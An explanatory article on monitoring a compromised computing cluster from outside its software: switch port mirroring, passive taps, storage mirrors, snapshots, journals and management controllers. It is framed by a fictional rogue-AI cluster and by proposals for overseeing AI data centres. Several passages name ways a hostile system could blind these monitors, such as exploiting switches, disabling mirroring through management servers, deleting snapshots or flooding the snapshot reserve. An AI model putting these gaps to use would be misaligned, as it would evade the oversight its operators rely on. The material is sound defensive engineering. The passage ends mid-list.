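# Watching a compromised compute cluster from outside its software: port mirroring, storage mirroring and management controllers

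## The parts of a cluster that its own software does not run

A compute cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network so that they can work together on large jobs. Each server, or node, has its own processors, memory and operating system. The operating system starts every other program on the node and controls each program's access to memory, disks and the network. Administrators usually find out what a node is doing by logging in to it, listing the running programs and reading the log files. All of that output comes from software on the node, so an intruder who controls the operating system can hide a program from the list or delete a line from the log.

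A cluster's network switches, storage arrays and the small management controllers on its server boards have their own processors and software, separate from the nodes' operating systems. Each carries, stores or measures part of what the nodes do. An observer who no longer trusts the nodes and their software (together, the observed system) can take copies and readings from this equipment. Engineers call a path to a machine in-band if it passes through the machine's operating system and out-of-band if it does not. People hunting intruders were recording traffic from outside the affected machines in the 1980s, and since 2023 researchers have proposed similar arrangements for overseeing AI data centres.

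### A question about a rogue cluster

In May 2019, a user named conman posed this problem in question 147679 on Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, *Externally monitoring CPU/SSD activity without software access*. The site helps writers make invented worlds consistent. The wording here comes from a blog's repost, which includes all six answers. In the story, a secret government organisation switches on the most advanced cluster ever built and soon loses control of it. The staff restart a few small sections, which then go quiet for good. They conclude that an artificial intelligence has arisen in the machine and that they have just given it brain damage, so nobody may now make a physical change that interrupts any part of the cluster. The staff still want to know what the processors, memory and network are doing. They have plenty of money but few people, since every extra person could leak the secret.

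An edit to the question made the case harder by adding a completely foreign operating system that runs on the hardware and controls most of the machines that used to direct the cluster. Staff can log in to those machines when the AI allows it, but the AI generates everything they see on what looks like an ordinary command line. An in-band path to a hostile machine has this defect.

AlexP, a commenter with a long career in IT, did not believe a word of the premise. "They have been hacked," he or she wrote, and the right response was to take the data centre offline and restore it from backup. But conman wanted to keep the story, so AlexP took up the question of how to spy on the cluster without access to its software. The answer began with one word, "Easily", and went on to three channels:

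- The local network. Nodes reach each other through switches, and better switches can send a copy of the traffic on their other ports to one chosen port, where a recorder listens. This function is port mirroring, and intrusion detection systems routinely depend on it.
- The storage network. Large data centres keep their data on shared storage arrays instead of disks inside the servers, and an array can make a mirror copy of a server's disk while the server is using it.
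- The management network. Servers come with interfaces for remote operation, such as HP's iLO (Integrated Lights-Out), which have their own operating systems and sit on a segregated network.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the switches have operating systems that "cannot be taken over by the rogue AI". In a comment, AlexP called them "way too dumb" to join the conspiracy. The second is that the management interfaces "have nothing to do with the production operating system", which runs the cluster's real work.

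The advice was written for a story, and nobody in the thread tested it on real equipment. conman's verdict on the answer was that so much access "fits very nicely into the story". AlexP wrote of the copied traffic, "Whether this is useful or not, I cannot say." Still, the three channels exist in ordinary data centres, and none of them needs the nodes to cooperate. Several of the rival answers need that cooperation or break the rules of the story. One would freeze the whole system and run a copy of it in a simulated machine, which is an interruption. Another would move the runaway program to a node with a debugger attached, but the cluster's own software would have to move it. A third would plug a forensic workstation into a USB port, which the operating system's own driver controls on a running server, despite that answer's claim that hardware never needs software's permission. Starfish Prime's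 answer, which got the most votes, proposed the management systems that AlexP also named, along with probes on cables, thermal cameras and listening to power supplies. These physical measurements can show which parts are busy, but they take much more work to interpret than a copy of the data.

### What a cluster consists of

Real clusters vary more than the one in the story. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a cluster into four zones: the compute nodes, the data storage, the login machines that connect to outside networks, and the management servers that configure everything else. A node has the same kinds of parts as a laptop, though some nodes have no disk and some have accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do the heavy computation of AI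 training. A cluster may have a handful of nodes or tens of thousands.

The nodes are typically connected to more than one network. A very fast one carries the traffic of the computing jobs, over Ethernet or a specialised technology such as InfiniBand, and a slower Ethernet network carries maintenance traffic. AlexP wrote of "the local area network" as if there were only one. An observer who copied only the maintenance traffic would collect logins and configuration changes but none of the traffic from the computing jobs.

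On an Ethernet network, data travels in frames, short packages of bytes that begin with the hardware addresses of the receiver and the sender. A switch learns which addresses are reached through each of its ports and forwards each frame only to the port that leads to its receiver. A laptop plugged into a spare port therefore receives almost none of the traffic between other machines, so an observer needs the mirroring function to see it. A specialised chip in the switch forwards the frames. Next to it, a small general-purpose computer runs the switch's operating system and sets the chip's rules, including which ports to copy.

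A storage array is a cabinet of disks or flash drives with its own controllers and cache memory. The network between arrays and servers is a storage area network (SAN), and it often uses a separate technology, Fibre Channel, with its own switches and an adapter card in each server. Chandramouli and Hibbard note in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (NIST draft, July 2026) that a SAN presents remote storage as if it were attached locally to the server. What appears to the server as a plain disk is a virtual disk, called a volume, which the array has assembled from parts of many drives. Some SANs instead run over ordinary networking protocols, and their traffic may pass through the same switches as node-to-node traffic.

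The management controller is a small, separate computer on the server's board that reports on the server and can control it, usually through its own network socket. According to AlexP, staff can use it to start, stop, halt and reconfigure the machine, and to add or remove processors, network interfaces and storage interfaces. Nearly all of these are interventions, which conman's staff may not make, so the controller is useful to them only for the readings it can give without affecting the server.

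### One file write and one network message

A small invented cluster can show how data moves through this equipment. It has 64 nodes, with nodes 1 to 32 on switch A and nodes 33 to 64 on switch B. Each node has a single link of 25 gigabits per second (Gb/s) to its switch, so each switch can receive up to 800 Gb/s from its nodes. Each node also has a volume of 4 terabytes (TB) on a storage array, 256 TB in all, which it reaches over a separate Fibre Channel network. Each node has one management controller, on a third network that carries only management traffic.

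Suppose a program on node 5 saves a 12-kilobyte text file. The program passes the text and the file's name to the operating system, which treats the 4 TB volume as a row of about 977 million numbered blocks of 4,096 bytes each. The operating system picks three free blocks for the text and uses other blocks to record the file's name and which three blocks hold its contents. It often keeps all of this in memory for some seconds before sending anything. The adapter card then issues write commands, each containing a volume number, a starting block number, a length and the data. The Fibre Channel switch forwards the commands to the array, which stores the data and confirms. If someone has set up a mirror copy, the array repeats the writes on a second volume.

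At this point the array has every byte of the file, but no record that the bytes form a file or of which program wrote them, because the write commands don't include that information. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's definition of block storage, the host's operating system manages the blocks. The array also has the file's name, but only as bytes in another block, and a reader has to know the file system's layout to find it.

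When a program on node 5 sends one megabyte to a program on node 40, the operating system cuts the message into about 685 pieces, because an ordinary Ethernet frame holds up to 1,500 bytes and the usual internet protocols use 40 of them for headers. The network card puts the frames on the cable, which takes about a third of a millisecond at full speed. Switch A reads the destination address on each frame and passes it to switch B, which passes it to node 40, where the operating system reassembles the message. A mirrored port on either switch would provide a full copy of every frame, including both addresses, and a recorder with a clock could add the time of each. The copy would not show what the receiving program then does with the data, because that happens inside node 40.

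The management controller of node 5 is not involved in either event. It records the machine's state, such as whether it is on and how hot it is, but nothing about the file or the message.

### Coverage, legibility and independence

The usefulness of an outside channel depends on its coverage, legibility and independence. Coverage is the share of the observed system's activity that passes the point where the observer makes the copy. Legibility is how well the observer can interpret the copy. A channel is independent if the observed system cannot alter it or shut it off.

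Coverage depends mainly on where the observer records data. The 64-node cluster has 2,016 pairs of nodes. If every pair exchanges the same amount of data, a recorder on the connection between the two switches captures the traffic of 1,024 pairs, or 51%. A recorder that copies every node port on switch A captures 1,520 pairs, or 75%, but misses everything that nodes 33 to 64 send among themselves. Covering every pair requires recording at both switches. Even then, two programs on the same node can exchange data without sending a frame outside it. Storage has similar gaps. Guo and colleagues describe clusters in which each node has a burst buffer, a fast local store that holds data during a job and transfers it to shared storage later. Anything a program writes there and deletes before the transfer never reaches a storage array.

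Nodes in fast clusters often read and write each other's memory directly. Guo and colleagues warn that this may bypass the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its protections. A monitoring program on the node can miss such transfers, but the data still has to cross a cable and a switch, so a copy of the traffic on the right network would include it.

Some parts of a copy are easier to read than others. The nodes must put standard addresses on their frames so that unmodified switches can deliver them, so an observer can nearly always tell which node sent how much to which other node and when. The contents of the frames, and of the blocks on a volume, don't have to follow any standard. An observer who knows the file system can rebuild the files from the blocks, but conman's staff face an operating system that nobody has seen before, and they could have a perfect copy of all 256 TB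 without being able to name one file. Researchers call this distance between raw bits and their meaning the semantic gap.

AlexP's answer is weakest in its two assumptions, both of which concern independence. Software made for the nodes will not simply run on a switch with a separate operating system, but an intruder could still log in to the switch with a stolen password or use a flaw in it. Starfish Prime remarked in the same thread that networking gear is probably riddled with exploits that governments hold. The remark was meant to encourage the staff, but a hostile AI that found such an exploit could use it just as well. The question also counts against AlexP's assumptions, because conman's edit puts almost all of the cluster's networked hardware under the AI's control.

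AlexP also argued that network engineers, not the computer administrators, usually run the switches. That may well be true in an ordinary company, but Guo and colleagues report that in high-performance clusters the switches of both the management network and the fast network often belong to the management zone. Whoever takes over the management servers at such a site can probably also reconfigure the switches and turn off the mirroring. Taking over those servers may be easy, because depending on the configuration, full administrator rights on one compute node can amount to the same rights on every system in the cluster.

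The claim about management interfaces is too strong. A controller that can start and stop a server has electrical connections to that server, and by 2019 security researchers had found ways to break into such controllers. The segregated network protects the controllers only while no machine on it is compromised. The management servers that Guo and colleagues describe run the hardware management software and also connect to the other zones.

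AlexP's only explicit assumption about storage is that the array has its own operating system. Guo and colleagues write that storage in these clusters generally cannot be separated from the compute nodes in terms of administrative privilege. Their point concerns who holds which rights, which does not change the path a write takes. An array whose administrator accounts have no connection to the cluster's accounts would keep copying even after every node was compromised. But the staff would have to separate those accounts before a compromise, while they can still trust the machines they use to do it.

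## Copying network traffic: from modem lines to switch port mirroring, 1986–2007

In August 1986 an intruder attacked the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California. The first sign was that the laboratory's accounting program could no longer balance its books, because someone had added a user account without a billing address. Staff deleted the account, then noticed somebody with a system manager's powers trying to change the accounting records. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Stoll and his colleagues let the intruder continue, attached line printers and recorders to every line leading into the attacked computer, and printed whatever came through.

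An RS-232 serial line, which connected terminals and modems to computers, carries characters one bit at a time as voltages on a wire, so a second receiver on the same wire gets the same characters. The intruder came back within a few days, and a printer recorded every key he pressed, including the commands he used to exploit a bug in the text editor Gnu-Emacs and make himself system manager. Once the staff knew that he came in through X.25 lines, which led to the public data networks of the time, they recorded traffic in both directions on those lines. They captured virtually all of his sessions on printers and the floppy disk of a nearby computer. Over ten months the laboratory watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30.

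The intruder could have tampered with a monitoring program on the attacked computer. He turned off accounting and audit records wherever he could, disconnected quickly if he found a system manager logged in, and searched the staff's e-mail for signs that anyone had noticed him. Stoll adds that such a program takes computing time, must run with high privileges that may open new security holes, and would have alerted the intruder. The printers had none of these drawbacks, and not even a system manager could detect them from inside the computer. The staff discussed the case by telephone instead of over the network, and planted a few false e-mails to make the intruder feel safe.

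The intruder's commands crossed the lines as plain text, so a personal computer could scan them for the names of accounts he had stolen and, at a match, dial the operator's pager by modem. The recordings omitted some sites that the intruder entered by paths the laboratory could not monitor, so Stoll had to infer those break-ins. A separate record of connections on the local network was hard to use at first because nobody knew its file format and its clock had drifted by several hours.

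### How switches hid the traffic

Ethernet networks of that period were nearly as easy to record as a serial line. All the stations shared one cable, or each had its own cable to a hub, which repeated whatever arrived on one port out of all the others. Every station therefore received every frame. Its network card normally discarded frames addressed to others, but the owner could set the card to keep them all. Anyone with a computer on the network, whether an administrator or an intruder, could listen to everyone else.

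Switches stopped a recorder on an ordinary port from seeing all the traffic on a network, because they forward each frame only towards its receiver. According to Cisco's guide to its Catalyst switches, such a recorder captures only the traffic that the switch floods to all ports, such as broadcasts and frames for an address it has not yet learned.

Switch makers responded with port mirroring. Cisco calls it SPAN, for Switched Port Analyzer, and each vendor had its own commands for it. *Remote Network Monitoring MIB Extensions for Switched Networks Version 1.0* (Waterman, Lahaye and colleagues, 1999) defined a common interface, so that one management program could set up mirroring on switches from different makers. The interface allows copying from one port to another, from many ports to one, or from many to many.

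The standard also includes ways to check how faithful a copy is. A switch can report whether it can copy damaged frames, whether it copies frames without altering them, and whether any good frames go uncopied. Waterman and colleagues warned that copying many ports to one, or a fast port to a slower one, may cause congestion, and they added a counter for dropped copies. The counter records how many times the switch noticed that it was dropping copies, which may differ from the number of frames dropped, so a value above zero means that the record has gaps but does not show how large they are.

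### A mirror session, from source port to recorder

Suppose an observer wants to record the traffic of node 5 in the 64-node cluster, and the node's cable runs to switch A. An administrator with rights on the switch creates a mirror session by naming node 5's port as the source and the port connected to the recorder as the destination. A session can have several source ports. On many switches, the source can also be a VLAN (virtual local area network), a group of ports that the switch treats as a separate network.

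The administrator then chooses which direction of traffic to copy. The directions are named relative to the switch, so "receive" copies what node 5 sends to the switch, and "transmit" copies what the switch sends to node 5. The default in the 1999 standard is to copy both.

The switch's forwarding hardware makes the copy, without any help from the node that sent the frame. Cisco describes how this works on the Catalyst 4500 series, an older design. The switch puts each arriving frame into shared memory while it works out where to send it. A frame from node 5 to node 40 normally joins one queue, for the port that leads to switch B. During a mirror session, the same stored frame also joins the queue for the mirror session's destination port, and a counter attached to it starts at two. Each port that reads the frame out of memory lowers the counter by one, and when the counter reaches zero,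 the switch frees the space.

While mirroring is on, the destination port sends only the copied frames. They go to a recorder, a computer whose network card accepts every frame, no matter which address it was sent to. The recorder's software timestamps the frames and writes them to disk. By default, the switch drops anything the recorder sends back, so a faulty or compromised recorder cannot put frames into the cluster through that port.

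The copies do not necessarily show which source port they came from. Cisco gives an example in which an observer at the destination cannot tell the frames of two source ports apart. The switch can add the VLAN number to each copy, but this helps only if the ports belong to different VLANs. The sender's address in the frame usually identifies the port, but a hostile node can write a false address. To be certain, the observer has to mirror the suspect port in a separate session.

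However, a switch supports a limited number of sessions. Cisco's *Configuring SPAN*, a manual chapter updated in September 2024, lists two traditional sessions for Nexus 7000 data-centre switches and a pool of 12 resources for further ones. A session that copies traffic in one direction uses one resource, and a session that copies both directions uses two. These limits are far too low to give each of 32 nodes its own session.

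Some switches can also send the copies to their own processor, which saves buying a recorder. On the Nexus 9000 series, Cisco limits this by default to 50 kilobits, or about four full-size frames, per second, so it is useful for troubleshooting but cannot record a cluster's traffic.

Mirroring can disturb the traffic it copies, depending on the switch. On the Catalyst 4500, a congested destination port drops copies, but nothing else is affected. On the smaller 2900XL and 3500XL models, according to Cisco, waiting copies occupy part of the shared memory, and the monitored ports may slow down. On the Catalyst 6500, copying transmitted traffic can take up significant resources and affect users. The staff in conman's story must not interrupt anything, so they would need to know which model they have before turning on mirroring.

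### Mirroring to another switch, another site or a cloud machine

In local mirroring, the source and destination ports are on the same switch. In remote mirroring, which Cisco calls RSPAN, the source switch floods the copies into a VLAN reserved for them, and that VLAN carries them to a destination port on another switch. Cisco notes that the copies cannot cross a router this way, because a VLAN exists only within a local network.

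Encapsulated mirroring (ERSPAN) removes that limit. According to Cisco's *Configuring ERSPAN*, the source switch wraps each copy in a packet that can travel over an ordinary IP network, and a device at the other end unwraps it. The recorder can then be in another building or city.

With both methods, the copies take capacity from the cluster's own traffic unless the operator provides separate links, and encapsulation makes each copy longer than the original. Every switch or router on the way can lose, delay or alter the copies, so the observer has to trust more equipment than with a recorder plugged into switch A.

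Customers who rent machines in a public cloud cannot plug anything into the provider's switches, so providers offer mirroring as a service. Amazon Web Services introduced its service in 2019, and Google Cloud offers one called Packet Mirroring. The customer selects virtual machines (simulated computers that share the provider's hardware), and the provider copies their traffic to a recorder, usually another virtual machine. An intruder who controls only a rented machine's operating system cannot turn off the mirroring. But the customer controls the mirroring and the machines through the same cloud account, so an intruder who steals an administrator's password for that account may gain control of both.

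### Passive taps

A network tap copies the signal in the cable and does not rely on the switch. On a fibre-optic link, a passive tap is a splitter that sends part of the light to the original receiver and the rest to the recorder. It needs no power and has no network address, so nobody can log in to it. It has no queue, so it cannot drop or reorder frames, and it passes damaged frames along with good ones. Fibre links usually have a separate fibre for each direction, so the recorder needs two inputs per link. Gigabit copper cables are harder to tap because both ends send over the same wires at the same time, and the tap needs powered electronics to separate the two signals.

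To install a tap, a technician has to unplug the cable and connect both sides to the tap, and the link is down in the meantime. A node with a second link may keep running over that one, but node 5 has only one link and would lose its network connection. conman's staff may not cut that connection, so they can use taps only if someone installed them before the trouble began. An administrator can start port mirroring remotely, without unplugging a cable.

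Taps can also require a lot of equipment. Recording all traffic between switch A and its nodes takes 32 taps and 64 recorder inputs. A tap on the connection between the two switches needs far less equipment, but it captures traffic for only the 51% of node pairs that communicate across that connection.

### When the copies do not fit

A network link carries traffic in both directions at once, while a mirror port sends copies in only one. A single busy port can therefore produce up to twice as much copied traffic as a mirror port of the same speed can carry. This problem, called oversubscription, gets worse with more source ports, and the switch has to drop whatever does not fit.

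The 32 node ports of switch A each have a capacity of 25 Gb/s. At 10% load, the nodes send 32 × 2.5 = 80 Gb/s into the switch, and the switch sends 80 Gb/s back to them. A mirroring session that copies both directions therefore sends 160 Gb/s to the destination port. If that port runs at 100 Gb/s, the switch drops at least 60 Gb/s of the copied traffic, or 37.5%. A buffer delays this loss only briefly, because the excess of 7.5 gigabytes per second fills a 40-megabyte buffer in about 5 milliseconds.

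Some of those copies are duplicates, because a frame from node 5 to node 6 enters the switch through one source port and leaves through another. If every node sends equally to all 63 others, about 39 of the 160 Gb/s is second copies. Removing them would still leave about 121 Gb/s, too much for the port.

Copying only the frames that enter switch A from its nodes reduces the load to 80 Gb/s, which fits. This captures everything nodes 1 to 32 send, but misses what reaches them from elsewhere, because those frames enter the switch through other ports. Under the same assumption of equal traffic, nodes 33 to 64 send about 41 Gb/s to the nodes on switch A, and the recorder receives none of it. For a conversation between node 5 and node 40, it has only node 5's half. A second such session on switch B, with its own recorder, captures the other half. Together, the two recorders hold one copy of every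 frame the 64 nodes send. Frames from outside the cluster are still missing, so the observer also has to record the outside connection.

The 80 Gb/s is an average, and even the one-way session begins to lose frames once the average load stays above 12.5%. When all 32 nodes send at full speed, the copies total 800 Gb/s, and the destination port can pass on only an eighth of that. The heaviest losses therefore occur in the busiest periods, which may well be the ones that interest the observer most. The recorder must also keep up with the traffic it receives. At 80 Gb/s, that is 10 gigabytes per second, enough to fill 256 TB, the combined size of all the cluster's volumes, in about seven hours.

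### Comparing a mirror port with a tap

In *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring* (2007), Zhang and Moore of Queen Mary, University of London, measured how a mirror port affects the traffic it copies. They joined two Cisco Catalyst 2950 switches with a 1 Gb/s link and sent traffic across it from ordinary PCs on both sides. One switch mirrored both directions of the link to another 1 Gb/s port, and a fibre splitter in the link provided a second, undisturbed copy. Two capture cards with synchronised clocks recorded the copies, and the researchers searched the mirror's record for each frame in the splitter's record. They repeated the experiment with an HP ProCurve 2824 as the mirroring switch.

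The tests used three kinds of traffic: frames of the maximum size, frames of the minimum size, and a replay of real traffic from a university department with 100 users. The paper gives the two loads as about 60–70% and 130–140% of the link's capacity, with both directions added together. The table shows the share of frames out of order in the mirror's record of both directions, and the share missing from it at the higher load.

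| Traffic | Mirroring switch | Out of order, lower load | Out of order, higher load | Missing, higher load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-size frames | Cisco | 21.1% | 39.1% | 26.7% |
| Maximum-size frames | HP | 17.1% | 35.7% | 27.0% |
| Minimum-size frames | Cisco | 8.8% | 45.7% | none |
| Minimum-size frames | HP | 11.6% | 24.8% | none |
| Real traffic | Cisco | 30.7% | 34.5% | 0.0031% |
| Real traffic | HP | 12.1% | 21.3% | 0.0077% |

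The loss of maximum-size frames almost exactly matches the share of traffic that exceeded the mirror port's capacity. In the Cisco test, the link carried about 1,360 megabits per second, and the mirror port could pass on 1,000. The excess of 360 is 26.5% of the total, and the measured loss was 26.7%. The same calculation gave 37.5% for switch A.

At that load the copies arrived about 2,400 microseconds late on average. At 1 Gb/s, that delay corresponds to a queue of about 200 full-size frames, so the port's buffer was probably full the whole time. The delay was much smaller at the lower load, but it still varied by some microseconds from frame to frame.

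The results for small frames are harder to accept as described. Zhang and Moore suggest that short frames do not easily overflow the buffer, even when the average load exceeds the link's capacity. But an excess of 30% on a 1 Gb/s port would add up to about 11 gigabytes over the five minutes they recorded, more than any such switch can buffer. The small frames probably never overloaded the mirror port. The same doubt applies to the real traffic, where the losses were tiny. In their abstract, they also claim significant effects on loss at very low levels of use, but no test at the lower load lost any frames.

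The reordering results are more reliable. Most of the reordering comes from merging two directions of traffic into one stream. Frames that cross the link in opposite directions at nearly the same moment queue at the mirror port, and the switch may send the later one first. Within a single direction, most tests had fewer than one frame in a thousand out of order. The paper does not explain the two exceptions, both on the Cisco switch, where 29.2% of frames were out of order in the test with small frames at the higher load and 7.8% in the test with real traffic at the lower load.

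Common network protocols number their data, so a recorder can usually rebuild a message from frames that arrive in the wrong order. But the recording doesn't reliably show which of two nodes sent first when the difference is a few microseconds. Zhang and Moore recommend a tap for any analysis that depends on the order of frames or the exact gaps between them. The switches they tested are now old, and the percentages will differ on current ones, but a mirror port that merges traffic from many sources still has to queue it.

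### What a complete capture contains

If the observer has enough recorders and loses no frames, they can reassemble node 5's message to node 40 and, if the nodes did not encrypt it, read it. Over days of recording, the observer can also learn which nodes work together, when a job starts and stops, and which node has begun to contact a machine it never contacted before.

A mirror port may still omit some frames. Every Ethernet frame ends with a checksum, and a switch that finds an error usually drops the frame on arrival. Cisco says that SPAN cannot capture such frames. An engineer looking for a bad cable needs them, but they matter less to an observer of a hostile cluster because they never reach another node. They might still have shown what the sender was attempting.

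Some newer switches can copy the frames they discard. *Nexus 9000*, Cisco's white paper on a feature named SPAN-on-Drop, lists discarded frames that are too long, have no known route, belong to a VLAN that the switch cannot match, or arrive at a full queue. A run of frames with no known route could be a sign that a node is searching the network for other machines.

Mirroring can also miss the switch's own messages. According to Cisco's *Guidelines and Limitations for ERSPAN*, encapsulated mirroring on the Nexus 7000 series leaves out every packet generated by the supervisor, the module that runs the switch's operating system. If an intruder logged in to the switch and sent something from there, the switch's mirror could miss it, but a tap on the outgoing cable would catch it. On networks that carry storage traffic over Ethernet, Cisco also excludes pause frames, which are requests to stop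 sending briefly.

The opposite error also occurs. Cisco warns that the switch sometimes copies a frame to the recorder without sending it out of the source port. Broadcasts and flooded traffic can produce such copies. A frame in the record therefore does not always prove that the node on that port received it.

The largest gap is whatever happens inside a node or on separate links between accelerators, and better recorders cannot fill it. The observer can sometimes work out what happened from the traffic before and after. In the Berkeley case, Stoll saw files of encrypted passwords being downloaded to the intruder's own computer, where nobody could watch him. Within a week the intruder logged in to new accounts with the correct passwords, all of them English words or names of people or places. Stoll concluded that the intruder was encrypting a dictionary word by word and comparing the results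 with the stolen files. Stoll could also estimate the size of the dictionary and the speed of the computer from the time the intruder took and the passwords he found.

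## Copying storage volumes: mirrors and snapshots in storage area networks, from the 1990s

A network recorder permanently loses any frame it fails to capture in transit, but data on a storage array stays there until something overwrites it. An observer who arrives after a compromise has begun can therefore still copy what the nodes stored earlier. Arrays have been able to copy their own volumes since the 1990s, and most of the methods need no help from the nodes.

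### Backups, disasters and the first products

Backing up a large database to tape takes hours. If the database changes during the backup, the tape holds blocks copied at different times, which may contradict one another. Companies used to avoid this by shutting the database down until the backup finished. A storage array that can copy a volume makes the shutdown unnecessary, because the tape drive reads the copy while the database keeps using the original. ITWeb, a technology news site, described this use of arrays from the storage maker EMC with Informix databases.

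The other reason to mirror storage was to prepare for the loss of a whole site. The aluminium producer Reynolds Metals had planned for up to ten days of recovery after a disaster. ITWeb's *EMC helps Reynolds metals move toward goal to shrink disaster recovery window* (1998) reports that the company installed EMC's arrays and mirroring software to cut this to four hours.

The mirroring software was the Symmetrix Remote Data Facility (SRDF), which keeps a copy of a volume on a second array, possibly in another city. ESJ's *SRDF, WDM Spell Disaster Recovery for EMC Corporation* (2000) dates it to 1994. EMC's *Multimillion Dollar Installation of Symmetrix Remote Data Facility SRDF* (press release, 22 May 1995) announced a long-distance version. The telephone company MCI had used it to move 1.5 TB from Maryland to Nebraska, more than 1,200 miles away. At the 45 megabits per second given in the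 release, 1.5 TB takes about three days to send. An MCI vice-president spoke of "minutes and hours", so MCI presumably used several lines at once.

IBM sold similar functions for its mainframes. Tech Monitor reported that the 3990 Model 6 disk controller gained two kinds of remote copying to improve disaster recovery. IBM later extended one of them to another array, and Prickett Morgan wrote that this version could copy data up to 43 kilometres away without involving the host computer.

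Network Appliance, now NetApp, instead built a file server that could freeze a view of all its files in about a second without copying them. *File System Design for an NFS File Server Appliance* (Hitz, Lau and Malcolm, 1994) described the server soon after the company began to ship it. EMC's *Form 10-K* of March 1998, its annual report for 1997, also listed TimeFinder, which makes copies that an operator can detach from the original. EMC (2008) later announced a new version of RecoverPoint for continuous data protection, which usually means keeping a journal of every write.

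### Four ways to copy a write

When a write command from node 5 reaches the array, a controller typically puts the data in battery-backed cache, confirms the write to node 5, and moves the data to the drives later. The array can make its copy at several points in this process.

With a synchronous mirror, the array sends each write to a second volume and confirms it to node 5 only when both volumes have it. *Remote data mirroring system having a remote link adapter*, an EMC patent by Yanai, Vishlitzky and colleagues, describes how data goes from the cache of one array to the cache of a second array, which then writes it to its own disks.

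Waiting for a distant array slows the server. *Seneca* (Ji, Veitch and Wilkes, 2003), a paper from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, puts the best possible round trip across the continental United States at about 27 milliseconds, longer than a typical disk access. Many operators with a distant second site therefore use an asynchronous mirror, which confirms the write at once and sends the copy later. An observer with a second array in the same building can probably use a synchronous mirror without slowing the nodes much.

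A mirror keeps no history, so if an intruder wipes a log file, the array wipes it on the mirror too. Ji and colleagues remark that most mirroring schemes are built to "propagate errors at the speed of light". As a remedy, they mention a third copy that stays 12 hours behind the original.

A split mirror stops receiving changes from the original at a chosen moment. Veritas describes the procedure in the manual for its NetBackup software. Running transactions finish, new reads and writes stop briefly, the mirror catches up, and the operator splits it from the original. Later the mirror receives the changes it missed and can be split again. An observer of a hostile cluster cannot count on the nodes to finish their transactions, so the observer has to split the mirror without that step.

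Both kinds of mirror need a second disk for every original. At 5 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the first full copy of the invented cluster's 256 TB takes about 14 hours. Catching up after a split is much quicker. If 2% of the blocks have changed, the array copies about 5 TB, which takes 17 minutes.

A snapshot avoids the full copy. Hitz and colleagues treat the file system as a tree of blocks whose top entry leads to all the others. To take a snapshot, the server duplicates only that top entry. When a program later changes a block, the server writes the new version to free disk space and points the active tree to it, while the snapshot's tree still points to the old version. A table records which snapshots refer to each block, and the server does not reuse a block until all those snapshots have been deleted.

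Many arrays get the same result by moving the old data instead. The first time a block changes after a snapshot, the array copies the old contents to a reserve area and then writes the new data in the original location. That first change takes three disk operations instead of one, but later changes to the block do not. This is the original meaning of copy-on-write, though Hitz and colleagues also use the term for their own design.

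A new snapshot takes up almost no space and grows as the nodes overwrite old data. Hitz and colleagues found that a week of snapshots typically consumed 10 to 20% of the disk space on file servers of the early 1990s. A hostile system could deliberately push that figure much higher. If the operator of the 64-node cluster reserves 10% of the disk space, or 25.6 TB, for snapshots, nodes that overwrite old blocks at a combined 5 GB/s fill the reserve in about 85 minutes. The array then has to discard a snapshot or refuse further writes, depending on its design.

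A snapshot also shares its unchanged blocks with the original, so a failure of the array can destroy both. An observer who wants a separate copy can take a snapshot first and then spend the 14 hours copying it to other equipment. Since the snapshot does not change, all 256 TB come from the same moment.

A journal of every write keeps the most information. A device in the data path, or the array itself, stores each write with its time and its place in the sequence. The observer can then rebuild the volume as it was at any recorded moment by applying the writes up to that point to a starting copy. The journal takes a lot of space. If each of the 64 nodes writes 20 megabytes per second on average, together they produce about 111 TB a day and fill a 256 TB journal in little more than two days.

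Some methods keep versions of a block that others do not. Suppose block 900 of node 5's volume contains A at 12:00, when the observer splits a mirror and takes a snapshot. A program writes B to the block at 12:10, and an intruder overwrites it with C at 12:20. The table shows what each method holds for that block at 12:30 and what the method requires for all 64 volumes.

| Method | Block 900 at 12:30 | Extra space | Time until a full copy is ready |
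|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous mirror | C | 256 TB | 14 hours |
| Split mirror | A | 256 TB | 14 hours, then minutes for each new split |
| Snapshot | A | old versions of changed blocks | seconds |
| Journal of every write | A, B and C, with times | 256 TB for the starting copy, plus every later write | 14 hours for the starting copy |

Only the journal contains B. An hourly snapshot misses anything that a program writes and wipes within the hour.

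### Copying in the server, the storage network or the array

Ji and colleagues write that the server, an appliance on the storage network, or the array can do the duplication. Software on node 5 could send every write to two volumes. But an intruder who controls the operating system can leave writes out of the second volume or put false ones in, and no one could tell from the copy.

An appliance on the storage network passes each write on to the array and keeps a copy. Routing traffic through the appliance may interrupt the connection, so, like a network tap, it is best installed before a compromise. An optical splitter in a Fibre Channel cable can also give a recorder the raw commands, including read commands, which none of the array's own copies contain.

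Storage makers distinguished early on between software that runs in the array and software that runs in the customer's computer. EMC's *Form 10-K* (1996) calls the first kind "controller-based" and the second "host-based", and it puts SRDF in the controller-based group. Some functions involved both. Tech Monitor's *Cached controllers added for the new 9340 disk subsystem* reports that IBM's Concurrent Copy, which shortened backup times, required DFSMS/MVS, a mainframe software package.

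Even when the array does the copying, a server may issue the commands. The 1996 EMC filing lists a mainframe program, SRDF Host Component, among its tools for managing EMC hardware, and EMC slides from 2005 describe copies that the mainframe initiates. If a node is allowed to issue these commands, an intruder on it may be able to end a mirror or delete a snapshot. An observer therefore has to make sure the array accepts copy commands only from accounts and machines outside the cluster.

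Ji and colleagues designed their protocol for accidents such as broken links, failed arrays and burnt-out sites. They assume that a failed part stops sending data rather than sending false data. A hostile node that writes false data with valid commands causes no such failure, and the array copies the false data unchanged.

### A short sequence of writes

Snapshots and split mirrors taken without the server's cooperation are crash-consistent, meaning that they contain the writes that had reached the disk but not data still in the server's memory. A contributor to *Mirrored volume* (2005), a thread on Hewlett-Packard's user forum, compared such a copy to a mirrored disk pulled out of a running computer and put into another.

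Suppose a program on node 5 saves a text of 12 kilobytes, and the operating system sends five writes to the array, waiting for each to finish:

1. the first block of text
2. the second block of text
3. the third block of text
4. the list of blocks that belong to the file
5. the file's name, with a pointer to that list

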